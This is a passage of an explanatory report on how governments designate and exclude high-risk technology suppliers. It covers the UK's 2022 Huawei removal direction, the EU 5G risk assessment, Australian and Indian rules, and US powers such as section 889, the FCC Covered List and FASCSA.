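# High-Risk Suppliers in Critical Infrastructure: Government Designation, Removal and Vendor Concentration

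## What is a high-risk supplier, and why do governments single one out?

A high-risk supplier is a company that a government judges likely to undermine the security of the systems it supplies, or to be used by someone else to do so. Some governments call it a "high-risk vendor". The best-known example is Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer of telecommunications equipment. The member states of the EU (2019) found, in their risk assessment of 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, that only a handful of companies worldwide could equip a large operator. Huawei was one of the three biggest, alongside Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. Several governments have since kept Huawei out of their 5G networks, and some have ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment they had already installed.

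Mobile networks are part of a country's critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would quickly endanger lives, public order or the economy. So are electricity, water, banking, transport and hospitals, many of which rely on mobile networks. A network fault could therefore do damage well outside telecommunications. The Australian Government (2018) expected 5G to connect electricity and water systems, remote surgery and driverless vehicles.

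### Supplier access and the harms governments fear

An operator that buys a base station depends on the manufacturer for years after delivery. The manufacturer writes the software updates, logs in remotely to trace faults and ships spare parts. Some operators also pay it to run parts of their network, which the industry calls managed services. 5G increases this dependence because functions that used to sit in dedicated hardware now run as software. The EU assessors thought this would make weaknesses easier to patch, but they also expected the frequent updates to raise operators' exposure to their suppliers significantly. Australia's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (2025) tells operators that use contractors to make sure they can cut off a contractor's access themselves, to log everything the contractor does and to audit it often.

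The most familiar fear is espionage, in which the supplier, or a state working through it, copies calls, messages or records of users' locations. Sabotage covers shutting down the network, altering or rerouting its traffic, and using it to damage connected systems. A supplier can also do harm if it stops sending parts, updates or engineers, either by choice or because a government forbids it to continue.

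This last harm requires no hidden code or ill will, and in Huawei's case it came from American sanctions. In May 2020 the United States tightened those sanctions to keep American technology out of the chips that Huawei designs and uses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, or NCSC (2020), which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, concluded that Huawei would have to change its products substantially and build them with tools unknown to British inspectors, making oversight much harder and perhaps impossible. The agency therefore advised operators to buy none of the affected 5G equipment. Britain had treated Huawei as risky from the start, but the American sanctions were the new fact that led it to replace its limit on Huawei with a ban.

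### Core and radio access networks

How much harm a supplier could do depends on where its equipment sits. The core network consists of the central systems that check who a user is, route calls and data, and handle billing. The radio access network, which Australian documents call the "edge", consists of the masts and radios that connect phones to the core. In older networks, an operator could isolate the core and accept more risk at the masts. 5G weakens that separation because some sensitive functions move closer to the user to shorten response times.

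Governments drew different conclusions from this design. Australian ministers concluded in 2018 that the distinction between core and edge would disappear over time and that no combination of technical controls would reduce the risk enough. They gave an architectural reason but no test results. In January 2020 the NCSC advised operators to keep high-risk vendors out of the core but to allow them up to 35% of the 5G access network, measured both by traffic and by number of base station sites. It said the cap balanced the risk from the vendor against the risk of a market with too few suppliers. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. The EU assessors pointed out that the first 5G networks would add new radios to existing 4G cores, and that the larger change in architecture would come later.

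### Technical and non-technical risk

Technical risk comes from flaws in a product, such as careless code or weak protection against intruders, while non-technical risk comes from who controls or can influence the supplier. The law firm CMS describes non-technical risk in terms of dependencies and points of influence. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, says that under the EU's 2026 draft rules on suppliers, assessors would look at a foreign country's laws on access to data, its cybersecurity policies and its record of cyberattacks.

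The British criteria combine both kinds. The NCSC considers the quality and openness of a vendor's engineering, its past behaviour, its ability to keep supplying and its scale in British and foreign networks. It also considers how much influence the vendor's home state has over it, whether that state can mount cyberattacks on British interests, and whether domestic law could force the vendor to act against British law. Huawei did badly on almost every count. It held a large share of the market. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 could compel it to act harmfully, and the NCSC assessed that the Chinese state had attacked British networks and would do so again. Huawei's engineering was also poor. A board overseeing the inspection of its products in Britain raised serious concerns in 2018 and found "no material progress" a year later.

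These findings call for different remedies. A company can fix bad engineering, and inspectors can check the fix, but the company cannot change its home country's intelligence law. A clean inspection today also does not show what an update may contain next year, so laboratory results may not reassure a government worried about foreign control.

Australia's rule relies almost entirely on non-technical criteria. The test is whether a foreign government is likely to give the vendor "extrajudicial directions", meaning orders issued without a court process, that would conflict with Australian law. No one has to show that the vendor has ever misbehaved. The government publishes no list of vendors or countries, and operators must assess vendors themselves, including their subcontractors and any products they resell under their own names. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre calls the approach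 country-agnostic. Ministers did not name the vendors it would affect, but the Council on Foreign Relations, in CFR (2018), identified them as Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker.

Critics object that such a test does not really examine the company. *5G and National Security*, a commentary from the Brussels trade-policy institute ECIPE, argues that future screening will assess foreign governments and their hold over vendors, much as American online services came under suspicion after the 2013 disclosures about the US National Security Agency. This describes the Australian rule fairly but does not show that it is mistaken, since a state's power to compel a supplier is a real part of that supplier's situation. Under the rule, however, good conduct alone cannot clear a company, and the same reasoning would apply to a supplier from any country whose government has strong secret powers.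 The British agency warned operators not to assume that every high-risk vendor is Chinese.

A trusted supplier may also be dangerous to lose. If most of a country's banks run on one cloud company, an outage there could stop payments. This is vendor concentration, the dependence of many users or of one essential service on very few suppliers, and governments tend to respond to it with supervision instead of exclusion. In practice, distrust and concentration overlap. Huawei's large market share was one of Britain's reasons for concern, and the Australian centre concedes that some exposure to foreign direction may be unavoidable because so few companies make certain components.

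### From the 2012 House report to solar inverters

Official suspicion of Huawei predates 5G. On 8 October 2012, the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives reported that Huawei and ZTE posed a risk to national security because of their close ties to the Chinese government. Both companies and Chinese officials rejected the report within days (Burt, 2012, *Huawei, ZTE, China Strike Back at US Spying Claims*). Australia barred Huawei from bidding for its national broadband network that year.

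In 2018 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned operators that the risks of using ZTE equipment in existing British networks "cannot be mitigated", according to Lightwave's *UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns use of ZTE equipment poses national*. The article also cited a press report that the agency objected because Huawei was already there and a second Chinese supplier would be too much. Later British advice made this a general rule of no more than one high-risk vendor per network. Australia announced its 5G decision on 23 August 2018, a few weeks before a law allowing the government to issue directions to carriers took effect. The EU's joint assessment followed in October 2019, the British criteria and 35% cap in January 2020, and the British advice against new Huawei 5G equipment in July 2020.

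Restrictions have since spread to other sectors. In energy, the concern is solar inverters, which convert a panel's output into current for the grid. Many inverters connect to cloud servers, and PV Tech's *EU's revised cybersecurity law targets 'high risk' suppliers* cites a wholesaler's data showing that Huawei is a leading supplier in Europe. The draft EU rules could force the phase-out of installed products and would apply across 18 critical sectors, according to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*.

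Regulators evidently have to decide which products a security concern extends to. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (深圳市商务发展促进中心, 2026), a weekly trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government, reported on 1 June 2026 that Volvo Cars, a Swedish carmaker under Chinese ownership, had obtained the first individual authorisation under US rules on internet-connected vehicles. Three weeks later it reported that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had taken "toy drones" off its list of restricted equipment.

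### The families of instrument

Most restrictions begin with a designation, a formal act that names a supplier, product or country as a risk and permits restrictions. A direction is a binding order to operators to limit or end their use of a designated supplier's goods or services, or to remove them. Australia's rule uses no designation and leaves the judgement to operators.

The FCC, for example, keeps a list of banned suppliers. Since 2022 it has refused to authorise new models of equipment from Huawei and other listed companies. In June 2026 it announced a ban on importing more of their products, according to *US bans more Chinese tech imports* (China Economic Review, 2026). In July it voted to refuse any device, whoever makes it, that contains certain components from listed firms. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, spoke of closing a loophole. *FCC votes to bar devices with components from Chinese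 firms* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who said the vote was based on politics, not evidence. A practical weakness of banned lists is that anything they omit remains legal, so the regulator has to keep extending them, as the FCC has done.

India instead uses a list of approved sources. In March 2021, the government changed operators' licences to let its National Cyber Security Coordinator decide which categories of equipment must come from a "trusted source" and which suppliers qualify. The coordinator can also ban operators from buying from named sources, according to the law firm AZB & Partners (2021), but leaving a company off the approved list is enough to exclude it. Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung are approved, but Huawei and ZTE are not, which has in effect shut them out of Indian 5G, according to *跟风美国！印度拟强拆中国厂商电信设备* (2026), an article on the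 Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

The Indian scheme exempted older equipment, but the government is now reconsidering this. *India weighs rip-and-replace of legacy Chinese telecoms equipment* (Tomás, 2026) reported in September that the telecommunications department was asking operators about their exposure to Chinese equipment. The Home Ministry had requested this information, along with estimates of replacement costs, according to Free Press Journal's *India Mulls Replacing Legacy Chinese Telecom Equipment, Seeks Cost Estimates From Telcos*. Reliance Jio, the largest operator, has no Chinese equipment to replace. Industry insiders estimate that replacing the Chinese equipment of two competitors, Bharti Airtel and Vodafone Idea, would cost up to $3 billion. In September it was still unclear whether the state or the operators would pay.

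French authorities decide case by case whether an operator may use high-risk equipment, and they can refuse permission or grant it only for a limited time (Kara, 2026, *EU’s Evolving Governance of High-Risk Telecom Technology*). This lets officials consider where the equipment will be used and what it will do, but an operator cannot be sure of the decision when it plans a network.

A binding removal order applies to equipment that operators have already paid for. In October 2022, for example, UK ministers designated Huawei in one document and in another directed 35 operators to remove its equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027 (UK government, *Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022). Small operators often need a subsidy to survive such an order. The United States repays its smaller carriers for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment through a programme called "rip and replace".

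A procurement exclusion affects the rest of the economy least of these instruments, because it governs only what the state itself buys. On 22 June 2026, China's finance ministry barred government buyers from purchasing products made by 46 US companies. The commerce ministry, MOFCOM (2026), cited national security but also called the measure a response to Washington's expansion of its list of "Chinese military companies". The 46 are defence contractors and their affiliates, including parts of Lockheed Martin and the drone maker Shield AI, and the ban does not cover US-funded businesses operating in China. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) notes that US-Chinese trade in such sectors was already minimal. The exclusion therefore probably cost the companies little and served Beijing mainly as a response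 to Washington.

China has gone further where it depended on foreign products. In 2023, it banned US memory-chip maker Micron's products from critical infrastructure (eWeek, *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers*). Two years later, regulators ordered state-funded data centres less than 30% complete to remove foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them, according to sources quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025).

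China's order on cybersecurity software is its closest parallel to the Western case against Huawei. According to Lee (2026), in *China bans cybersecurity products from top US, Israeli firms*, China told companies to find and replace the products of more than a dozen US and Israeli firms by mid-2026. Officials warned that the software could send sensitive data abroad and, without offering evidence, accused the firms of ties to foreign intelligence agencies. Four of the listed firms, including CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, said they do not sell products in China.

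## How does the United Kingdom order a supplier's equipment removed?

A UK government minister designates a supplier and then orders named operators to limit or stop using its products. Parliament created both powers in 2021, more than a year after the government had promised to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G networks, so operators at first worked towards deadlines that had no legal force.

### From a cap to a ban in 2020

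In January 2020 ministers adopted the NCSC's limits on high-risk vendors. The UK government told a parliamentary committee that the limits would cover both 5G and full-fibre broadband, which runs optical fibre all the way to the customer's building. The American sanctions of May 2020 overturned this plan.

The sanctions explain why the government stopped operators from buying new Huawei equipment, but they explain less well why it required the removal of equipment made before the sanctions. Politics played a part in that decision. On 14 July 2020 the digital secretary said that MPs had sought a commitment to take Huawei out of 5G altogether, and offered removal by 2027 in response, according to the House of Commons' *UK Telecommunications* (2020). In its 2022 order, the government also gave a practical reason. Operators could repair older Huawei equipment only from stockpiles of parts that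 the sanctions had not affected, and the government expected too few sound parts to remain after 2027.

When asked how long removal would take, the digital department said that an earlier date would add cost and delay and make disruption to mobile networks more likely, according to parliamentary records republished on the website Parallel Parliament.

### Designation and direction under the 2021 Act

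The *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* added the powers to the *Communications Act 2003*. Section 105Z8 of the 2003 Act allows the Secretary of State, the cabinet minister in charge, to issue a designation notice against a supplier if the minister considers this necessary in the interests of national security. It lists twelve matters the minister may weigh. Several concern the product's quality and security, the reliability of its supply and maintenance, and how widely Britain and other countries use it. Others concern the people who make the product or own the supplier, including the countries they operate from, their conduct towards any country's national security, and how easily someone could compel them to act against it. The list is open-ended and no item is compulsory, so a minister could designate a company with excellent engineering because of who controls it.

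To order removal, the minister must give operators a designated vendor direction under section 105Z1, because a designation alone does not oblige anyone to remove equipment. The direction must pass a second test, which is that its requirements are proportionate to its purpose. It can prohibit operators from installing or using a supplier's products, or require them to remove, disable or modify what they have. It can apply to one function or one part of a network, and it can cover equipment that an operator bought before the Act existed. The minister must give operators a reasonable time to comply and review the direction periodically. Both tests depend on what the minister "considers" necessary or proportionate, and the Act does not require a court or regulator to approve the decision beforehand.

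The minister must normally consult the supplier before designating it, and both the supplier and the operators before giving a direction. The minister must also give reasons, send the supplier copies of the designation and direction, and lay them before Parliament. Each of these duties has an exception for national security, so the Act permits a direction that neither Parliament nor the supplier ever sees. The minister can also remove commercially sensitive passages from the copies and, on national security grounds, forbid operators and the supplier to disclose what a direction contains.

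Ofcom, the communications regulator, monitors compliance if the minister instructs it to under section 105Z12. It can then require an operator to survey its network, make willing staff available for interview and admit inspectors to business premises, with at least 28 days' notice. The minister, not Ofcom, decides whether the operator has broken the direction, after notifying it of the suspected breach and the proposed penalty and considering its reply.

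The penalty can reach 10% of the operator's turnover from its relevant business. If the breach continues after the decision, or after any further time the decision allows, the minister can add up to £100,000 a day. The minister can also seek an injunction, or give an urgent order where a breach creates an immediate risk of serious harm.

### The Huawei order of October 2022

The government consulted Huawei and 35 operators between 18 February and 21 March 2022. Huawei and 25 operators replied, some of which had no comments. Most operators accepted the security case and argued about dates and definitions, according to the UK government's *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022).

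Huawei rejected the whole case, denying that the Chinese state could compel it to harm Britain. It said that inspectors already examined its products more closely than its rivals' and warned that removal would leave operators too reliant on other vendors. It also said that the government had no evidence that the sanctions had made its products less reliable. The government replied that the combined risks of Huawei significantly exceeded those of other vendors, and that common rules for all vendors could not manage them. Huawei had a point about reliability, since the government itself said only that changes in manufacturing "may have reduced" it. The government's stronger argument was the one the NCSC had made in 2020, that the altered products would be difficult to inspect.

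The minister designated Huawei on 13 October 2022, and the direction took effect just after midnight that night. Its 35 recipients include the main mobile and broadband companies, as well as Tesco Mobile, the retailer Dixons Carphone, China Telecom and China Mobile. Some used no Huawei equipment, but the government included them because they were large enough, or important enough in one region, to create a security risk if they started. It encouraged smaller operators to follow the same rules but did not require them to. One respondent feared that these operators would ignore the rules and that this would discourage mergers, presumably because a buyer would inherit equipment it was not allowed to use.

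The UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* contains twelve requirements:

| No. | Requirement | Deadline or start date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do not use Huawei equipment bought after 31 December 2020 in 5G networks | 14 October 2022 |
| 2 | Do not use equipment that Huawei altered because of US sanctions, except in fibre access networks | 14 October 2022 |
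| 3 | Do not install such altered equipment in fibre access networks | 14 October 2022 |
| 4 | Do not install Huawei equipment in 5G networks, except to maintain what is already there | 14 October 2022 |
| 5 | Do not use Huawei's managed services, except specialist maintenance that only Huawei can provide | 14 October 2022 |
| 6 | Remove Huawei from mobile access networks serving sensitive sites | 28 January 2023 |
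| 7 | Limit Huawei to 35% of each 5G access network | 31 July 2023 |
| 8 | Limit Huawei to 35% of full-fibre and other gigabit access networks | 31 October 2023 |
| 9 | Remove Huawei from core network functions | 31 December 2023 |
| 10 | Remove Huawei's high-capacity transmission equipment from core networks | 31 December 2025 |
| 11 | Remove Huawei from 5G networks completely | 31 December 2027 |
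| 12 | Assess remaining Huawei equipment and updates, and supervise Huawei staff who have access to the network | In stages from 14 October 2022 to 14 April 2023 |

The cap on 5G access networks was a step towards full removal. It allows an operator to have active Huawei equipment at no more than 35% of its 5G sites, and it applies separately to each class of base station, such as large masts or small street-level units. In the government's example, an operator that has upgraded 6,000 of its 20,000 large sites to 5G may have Huawei equipment at up to 2,100 of the upgraded sites. The other 14,000 do not count, so the operator cannot dilute Huawei's share with masts that offer no 5G.

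A separate cap limits Huawei to 35% of a year's 5G traffic, which stops an operator from concentrating Huawei equipment at its busiest sites. When a phone uses two base stations at once and either contains active Huawei equipment, all of that phone's traffic counts towards the cap.

One respondent wanted the 35% limit to apply to every vendor. The government refused because there were too few alternatives to Huawei. The refusal makes sense because if an operator could choose only between Ericsson and Nokia, a 35% cap on each would leave 30% of its network without a supplier.

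Full-fibre networks face no removal date. Operators may keep Huawei equipment in up to 35% of a network, measured by the premises it passes, and may keep using sanctions-affected equipment installed before the order. The government said it treated fibre more leniently because the risk in fibre access was easier to manage and fixed-line operators had fewer alternative suppliers than mobile operators. The British measure is therefore narrower than a general ban on Huawei, even though in July 2019 Huawei had a larger share of fibre access (44%) than of mobile access (35%).

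The government treated core networks more strictly because they hold the most sensitive user data and a fault there can cause widespread outages. One operator asked the government to treat the 5G core differently from older cores. The government refused, so the deadline also covered equipment serving 2G and 3G phones.

The list of sensitive sites is secret, and the minister gave each affected operator only the locations relevant to it. The government said it was concerned about metadata at these sites, which is data about connections and devices rather than the content of calls. Someone who can see how many devices connect to a nearby base station, and what kind they are, may learn about the work done at the site.

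### The two deadlines that moved

The draft direction would have required operators to remove Huawei from the core by 28 January 2023 and to meet the full-fibre cap by 31 July 2023. Some operators replied that the pandemic and equipment shortages had delayed them, and that rushing the core migration would seriously disrupt service for millions of customers. The minister extended the deadlines to 31 December for the core and 31 October for fibre.

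The government admitted that the extensions would leave the country exposed for longer, so it required progress reports and told operators to meet the original dates where they could. It said that only a small number of operators had been at risk of causing outages, and it expected most to finish on time. The deadline for the 5G cap had already moved before the consultation, from an advisory date of January 2023 to July 2023. The government did not change the final deadline of 31 December 2027.

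At operators' request, the government also exempted antennas with very little active electronics and limited the ban on out-of-support equipment to 5G networks. It rejected one respondent's complaint that the cut-off for purchases after 31 December 2020 amounted to retrospective appropriation, because the Act expressly allows a direction to refer to earlier purchases.

### What is known about compliance

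BT, which owns the mobile operator EE, missed the deadline for removing Huawei equipment from its core network. On 2 January 2024 it said that non-Huawei equipment was carrying more than 99% of its core traffic, including all 4G and 5G data, and that the rest was on its 2G and 3G networks (Bloomberg's *BT Falls Short of Huawei Rip Out Deadline With 99% Data Moved*). On those figures, BT would probably have met a deadline that covered only the 5G core.

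Other operators may also have been late, according to ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024). The article warned of fines of £100,000 a day for non-compliance, but under the Act these can begin only after the minister has issued a decision against the operator. No fine for breaking the Huawei direction is publicly known. That is only weak evidence that ministers have imposed none, because the Act lets them forbid an operator to reveal even that it has received a notice of breach.

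In March 2025, during a committee debate on penalties for breaching designated vendor directions, the minister said that the government believed removal was on track for 2027 but declined to answer questions about individual cases (Parallel Parliament, *Draft Electronic Communications (Networks and Services) (Designated Vendor Directions) (Penalties) Order 2025*, 2025). Ofcom (2026) provided indirect evidence of progress, reporting that Ericsson had replaced Huawei as the main supplier of British mobile cores.

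More precise figures exist but are not public. The UK government's *Monitoring direction under s.105Z12 of the Communications Act 2003* required Ofcom to produce five reports, each due three months after a deadline, on the two 35% caps, the two removals from the core and the final removal from 5G. It does not cover the other seven requirements, including the one on sensitive sites, although the minister can seek information about those directly. For the caps, Ofcom collects percentages that operators calculate themselves, along with lists of the sites and equipment used in the calculations. The published version of the direction conceals which operators each report covers.

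In March 2026 someone asked Ofcom whether EE, Vodafone, O2 and Three had complied with each stage of the direction, and requested a list of any breaches. Ofcom replied on 28 April that it did not hold this information (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). Ofcom gathers data and reports to the Secretary of State, who determines whether operators have complied, so the reply does not mean that Ofcom found no breaches. It referred the requester to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and warned that a national security exception might apply to future requests.

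One minister sets the deadlines, decides whether an operator has missed them, chooses the penalty and decides what the public learns. A minister who has promised removal by 2027 also has a political interest in reporting that it is on track, and outsiders cannot check the claim. MPs can ask, but in March 2025 they received no answer about individual cases.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a map of the remaining Huawei equipment could help an attacker and an operator's replacement plans may be commercially valuable. Neither concern seems a good reason to withhold a national percentage, or to conceal whether the large operators met a deadline that has passed. BT voluntarily disclosed its own figure. The Act allows the minister to publish Ofcom's reports in whole or in part, with regard to the need to protect confidential business matters, so the minister is choosing to withhold this information.

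The government already publishes a comparable document, Ofcom's annual security report, which covers operators' general security duties and not the Huawei direction. The version published in March 2026 had sensitive passages blacked out but named two companies that Ofcom had fined over failures affecting emergency calls. Telecompaper's *UK Weekly* reported that in early December 2026 Ofcom also opened an investigation into Daisy, one of the 35 operators, over missing security reviews. That account does not link the case to Huawei.

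Ofcom's report on the 2025 deadline for transmission equipment was due on 31 March 2026. Its last report, on whether Huawei has left the 5G networks, is due on 31 March 2028, and the minister will have no legal duty to publish it.

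## Which laws let the United States exclude a supplier?

Several US laws, most passed since 2018, let different officials exclude a supplier on different grounds, whereas Britain has a single power. One company can fall under more than one of the US laws. Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act, section 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) govern what federal agencies and their contractors buy or use. The FCC's Covered List of banned equipment and a Commerce Department power also reach private buyers. None of these works quite like a British direction, which orders named operators to remove equipment they already own.

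FASCSA contains two separate powers, so the table has six rows. The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to government agencies.

| Power | Who decides | Required finding | Who must comply | Supplier's notice and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889 | Congress named five companies; the defence secretary can add others | For additions, a reasonable belief that the company has ties to the Chinese government | Agencies, contractors, and recipients of federal grants and loans | No notice or special appeal |
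| Covered List | A security agency or interagency body; the FCC publishes the entry | Unacceptable risk to national security or to Americans' safety | Anyone seeking FCC authorisation for a new model; carriers spending federal subsidies | No guaranteed notice; the FCC argues that appeals must go to its commissioners before a court |
| Commerce power | The commerce secretary | Undue or unacceptable risk from technology tied to a foreign adversary | Anyone under US jurisdiction who takes part in the transaction | An initial decision and 30 days to reply; ordinary federal lawsuit |
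| Section 3252 | The defence secretary or the head of a military department | Action is necessary and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The Pentagon and its contractors, for national security systems | No notice required; restricted review |
| FASCSA order | The homeland security secretary, defence secretary or Director of National Intelligence | A supply chain risk, on the recommendation of a federal council | Agencies under that official's authority, and their contractors | 30 days to reply; D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
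| FASCSA action by one agency (section 4713) | The head of the agency | Action is necessary and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | That agency and contractors working for it | 30 days to reply, which urgency can postpone; D.C. Circuit within 60 days |

### Section 889

Congress itself named the companies in section 889: Huawei, ZTE, the radio maker Hytera, and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. Since August 2019, the law has barred agencies from buying these companies' equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system. For the last three companies, the ban covers only certain security uses, such as guarding government buildings.

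Since August 2020 section 889 has also barred agencies from contracting with a business that uses the equipment, even for work unrelated to the contract. A software firm that sells to the Treasury could lose its eligibility because of a Huawei switch in one of its offices, unless the switch falls under a narrow technical exception. Congress made the judgement by statute, so the companies had no hearing and Huawei could only challenge the law itself. There is no public record of the defence secretary adding a sixth company before 2026.

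Congress used the same method for semiconductors in December 2022, when it passed a ban on agencies buying electronics that contain certain chips. The ban starts in December 2027 and does not require agencies to remove chips from equipment they already have, according to *Title 41* of the U.S. Code.

### The Covered List

The Secure Networks Act, signed in 2020, requires the FCC to publish a list of communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable security risk. The FCC adds entries based on findings by an interagency body, a national security agency or the Commerce Department, not on its own assessment of the risk. The Act also puts the section 889 companies on the list, and they became its first five entries on 12 March 2021.

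Steptoe's *The FCC's Covered List* describes the FCC's role after such a finding as non-discretionary. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FCC usually publishes the entry on the next business day, and that the interagency decision can also be quick and involve little formal process. An FCC bureau makes the entries on the commission's behalf, so the agency has argued in litigation that a supplier must ask the commissioners to review the bureau's action before it can go to court.

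Once equipment is listed, the FCC cannot authorise new models of it. Most devices that emit radio-frequency energy need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. This includes many products with no radio, because digital circuits and power supplies also emit such energy. Carriers also may not spend federal subsidies on equipment from listed companies. The entries for Huawei and ZTE are the basis for the rip and replace programme.

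Models with an existing authorisation normally stay on sale. In October 2025 the FCC created a way to ban their import and marketing, though not their use, and in June 2026 it did so for equipment added to the list in 2024 or earlier.

### From named companies to whole classes of product

All eleven entries made before December 2025 named companies. Besides the original five, they covered the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky, which appears twice, and several Chinese telecommunications carriers. The newer entries are mostly different, as the FCC (2026) list of 20 August shows:

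| Date added | What the FCC added | Main exceptions by 20 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2025 | All foreign-produced drones and their critical components; also equipment named in a 2024 defence law | Drones on a Pentagon-approved list and those that meet a "Buy American" test, both until January 2028; toy drones |
| 23 March 2026 | Foreign-produced consumer routers | Individually approved products |
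| 7 July 2026 | International telecommunications services of one company, Digitalsystem Technology | None |
| 28 July 2026 | Foreign-produced power inverters that work with the electricity grid and can connect to a data network | Inverters eligible for a US manufacturing tax credit; individually approved products |
| 28 July 2026 | Foreign-produced advanced robots | Individually approved products |

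In the 2024 defence law, Congress set a deadline for deciding whether equipment from the Chinese drone makers DJI and Autel was dangerous, as Mondaq's *In Unexpected First-of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* recounts. The FCC acted just before the deadline and included every other foreign manufacturer's drones as well.

"Foreign-produced" is a broad term. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* explains that a device designed in the United States but assembled abroad counts as foreign. A device assembled in the United States may also count as foreign, because American components must generally account for more than 65% of component costs, rising to 75% in 2029. The entries name no country, but the firm says people in the field widely understand them to be aimed at China.

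A manufacturer can ask the Pentagon or, for most products, the Department of Homeland Security for a "conditional approval". The manufacturer must disclose its owners, directors and suppliers, and submit a plan, with dates, for making products in the United States. Most approvals so far have gone to companies based in the United States or allied countries.

The demand for a manufacturing plan is hard to explain by cybersecurity alone. The official finding on routers cited the Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon hacking campaigns, in which attackers exploited vulnerabilities in consumer routers. A factory in any country can produce a router with such flaws, and the rule is based on where a company makes the product, not how well it secures it. Domestic production could still reduce the country's dependence on foreign factories, which is another aim of the findings. Goel and colleagues describe the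 result as "security-driven industrial policy", which seems accurate.

Acting quickly on whole classes of equipment has also led to mistakes. The government exempted some drones about two weeks after listing all foreign ones. Three weeks after the inverter entry, the Pentagon exempted inverters that cannot connect to the grid, because any harm from them would be local. It also clarified that the entry covered wired as well as wireless connections.

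The FCC's rule against devices with components from listed companies took effect in October 2026, and the agency soon added two unnamed devices that contained chips from a Huawei subsidiary to its Covered List. It also gave the American chipmaker Intel a waiver for foreign-made factory robots (TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*). *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) also describes a move from specific suppliers to entire categories, but the FCC still names individual companies, such as Digitalsystem.

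### The Commerce Department and Kaspersky

A May 2019 executive order allows the commerce secretary to prohibit transactions in information and communications technology that has ties to a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia. The secretary can ban one company's products or make rules for a whole class of products. Unlike the procurement laws, this power can stop a private company from selling to a private customer.

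The department used it against Kaspersky on 20 June 2024. It reasoned that the Russian government could compel the company to cooperate, and that Kaspersky could use its antivirus software's deep access to customers' computers to collect sensitive data, install malicious code or hold back updates. The department had sent Kaspersky an initial decision and considered its reply, but concluded that the safeguards the company offered were not enough. Kaspersky had to stop new sales to American customers on 20 July and updates on 29 September. Existing customers could legally keep using the software, although antivirus software soon becomes less useful without updates. The FCC added the products to the Covered List on 23 July, based on the Commerce finding.

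The FCC, by contrast, has issued waivers for its new classes of product so that owners of already authorised drones, routers, inverters and robots can still receive software fixes. Both choices are defensible, because a hostile supplier could use an update to attack its customers, but a device that receives no updates remains vulnerable to other attackers. The Commerce Department had a specific reason to distrust Kaspersky, whereas the FCC's classes include many manufacturers that nobody has accused of anything.

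Before 2026, Kaspersky was the only company publicly known to be subject to a prohibition of this kind. The Commerce Department also issued rules on Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles in January 2025, under which Volvo Cars later obtained its authorisation. The department still administers those rules, and the FCC's entry on robots excludes connected vehicles.

Elsewhere the FCC has taken over much of the work of excluding suppliers. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) describes the router entry as part of a policy shift from the Commerce power to the Covered List. Jeydel's *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* questions what purpose the department's technology office now has. Goel and colleagues say the government prefers the list partly because it is fast and its entries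 are hard to overturn in court. Both features disadvantage suppliers. Kaspersky received a draft decision from Commerce and a chance to answer it, but router makers had no comparable right.

### Section 3252

Section 3252 allows the defence secretary, or the head of a military department, to exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems. These include classified networks and systems for intelligence, codebreaking, military command and weapons. The official must find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The official must also notify congressional committees.

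The risk is that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system to spy on it, disable it or degrade it. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the related contract clauses apply only to covered defence work. A contractor may still use an excluded company's products in its other business.

The statute does not require the official to warn the supplier, and it allows the official to limit disclosure of the reasons (U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*). If the official limits disclosure, the supplier cannot bring a bid protest, the usual legal challenge to a contracting decision. The Energy Secretary has a similar power, including bans of up to two years, over systems connected with nuclear weapons (U.S. Code's *Title 10, §6327*).

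This secrecy makes it hard to know how often officials used section 3252 before 2026. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*, write that the government had used it against Kaspersky and Huawei, but they cite no order. The well-documented federal bans on those companies have other legal bases. Section 889 covers Huawei, while a Homeland Security directive and a separate act of Congress removed Kaspersky from federal systems starting in 2017. They may have confused section 3252 with these measures, or they may be referring to a decision that the Pentagon never published.

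### FASCSA orders covering many agencies

Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) in December 2018, partly so that agencies would stop assessing the same suppliers separately. The Act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which is made up of officials from the main security, purchasing and technology agencies. The council can begin a review when one of its members makes a referral, when any government body requests one in writing, or when a private person or company provides credible information.

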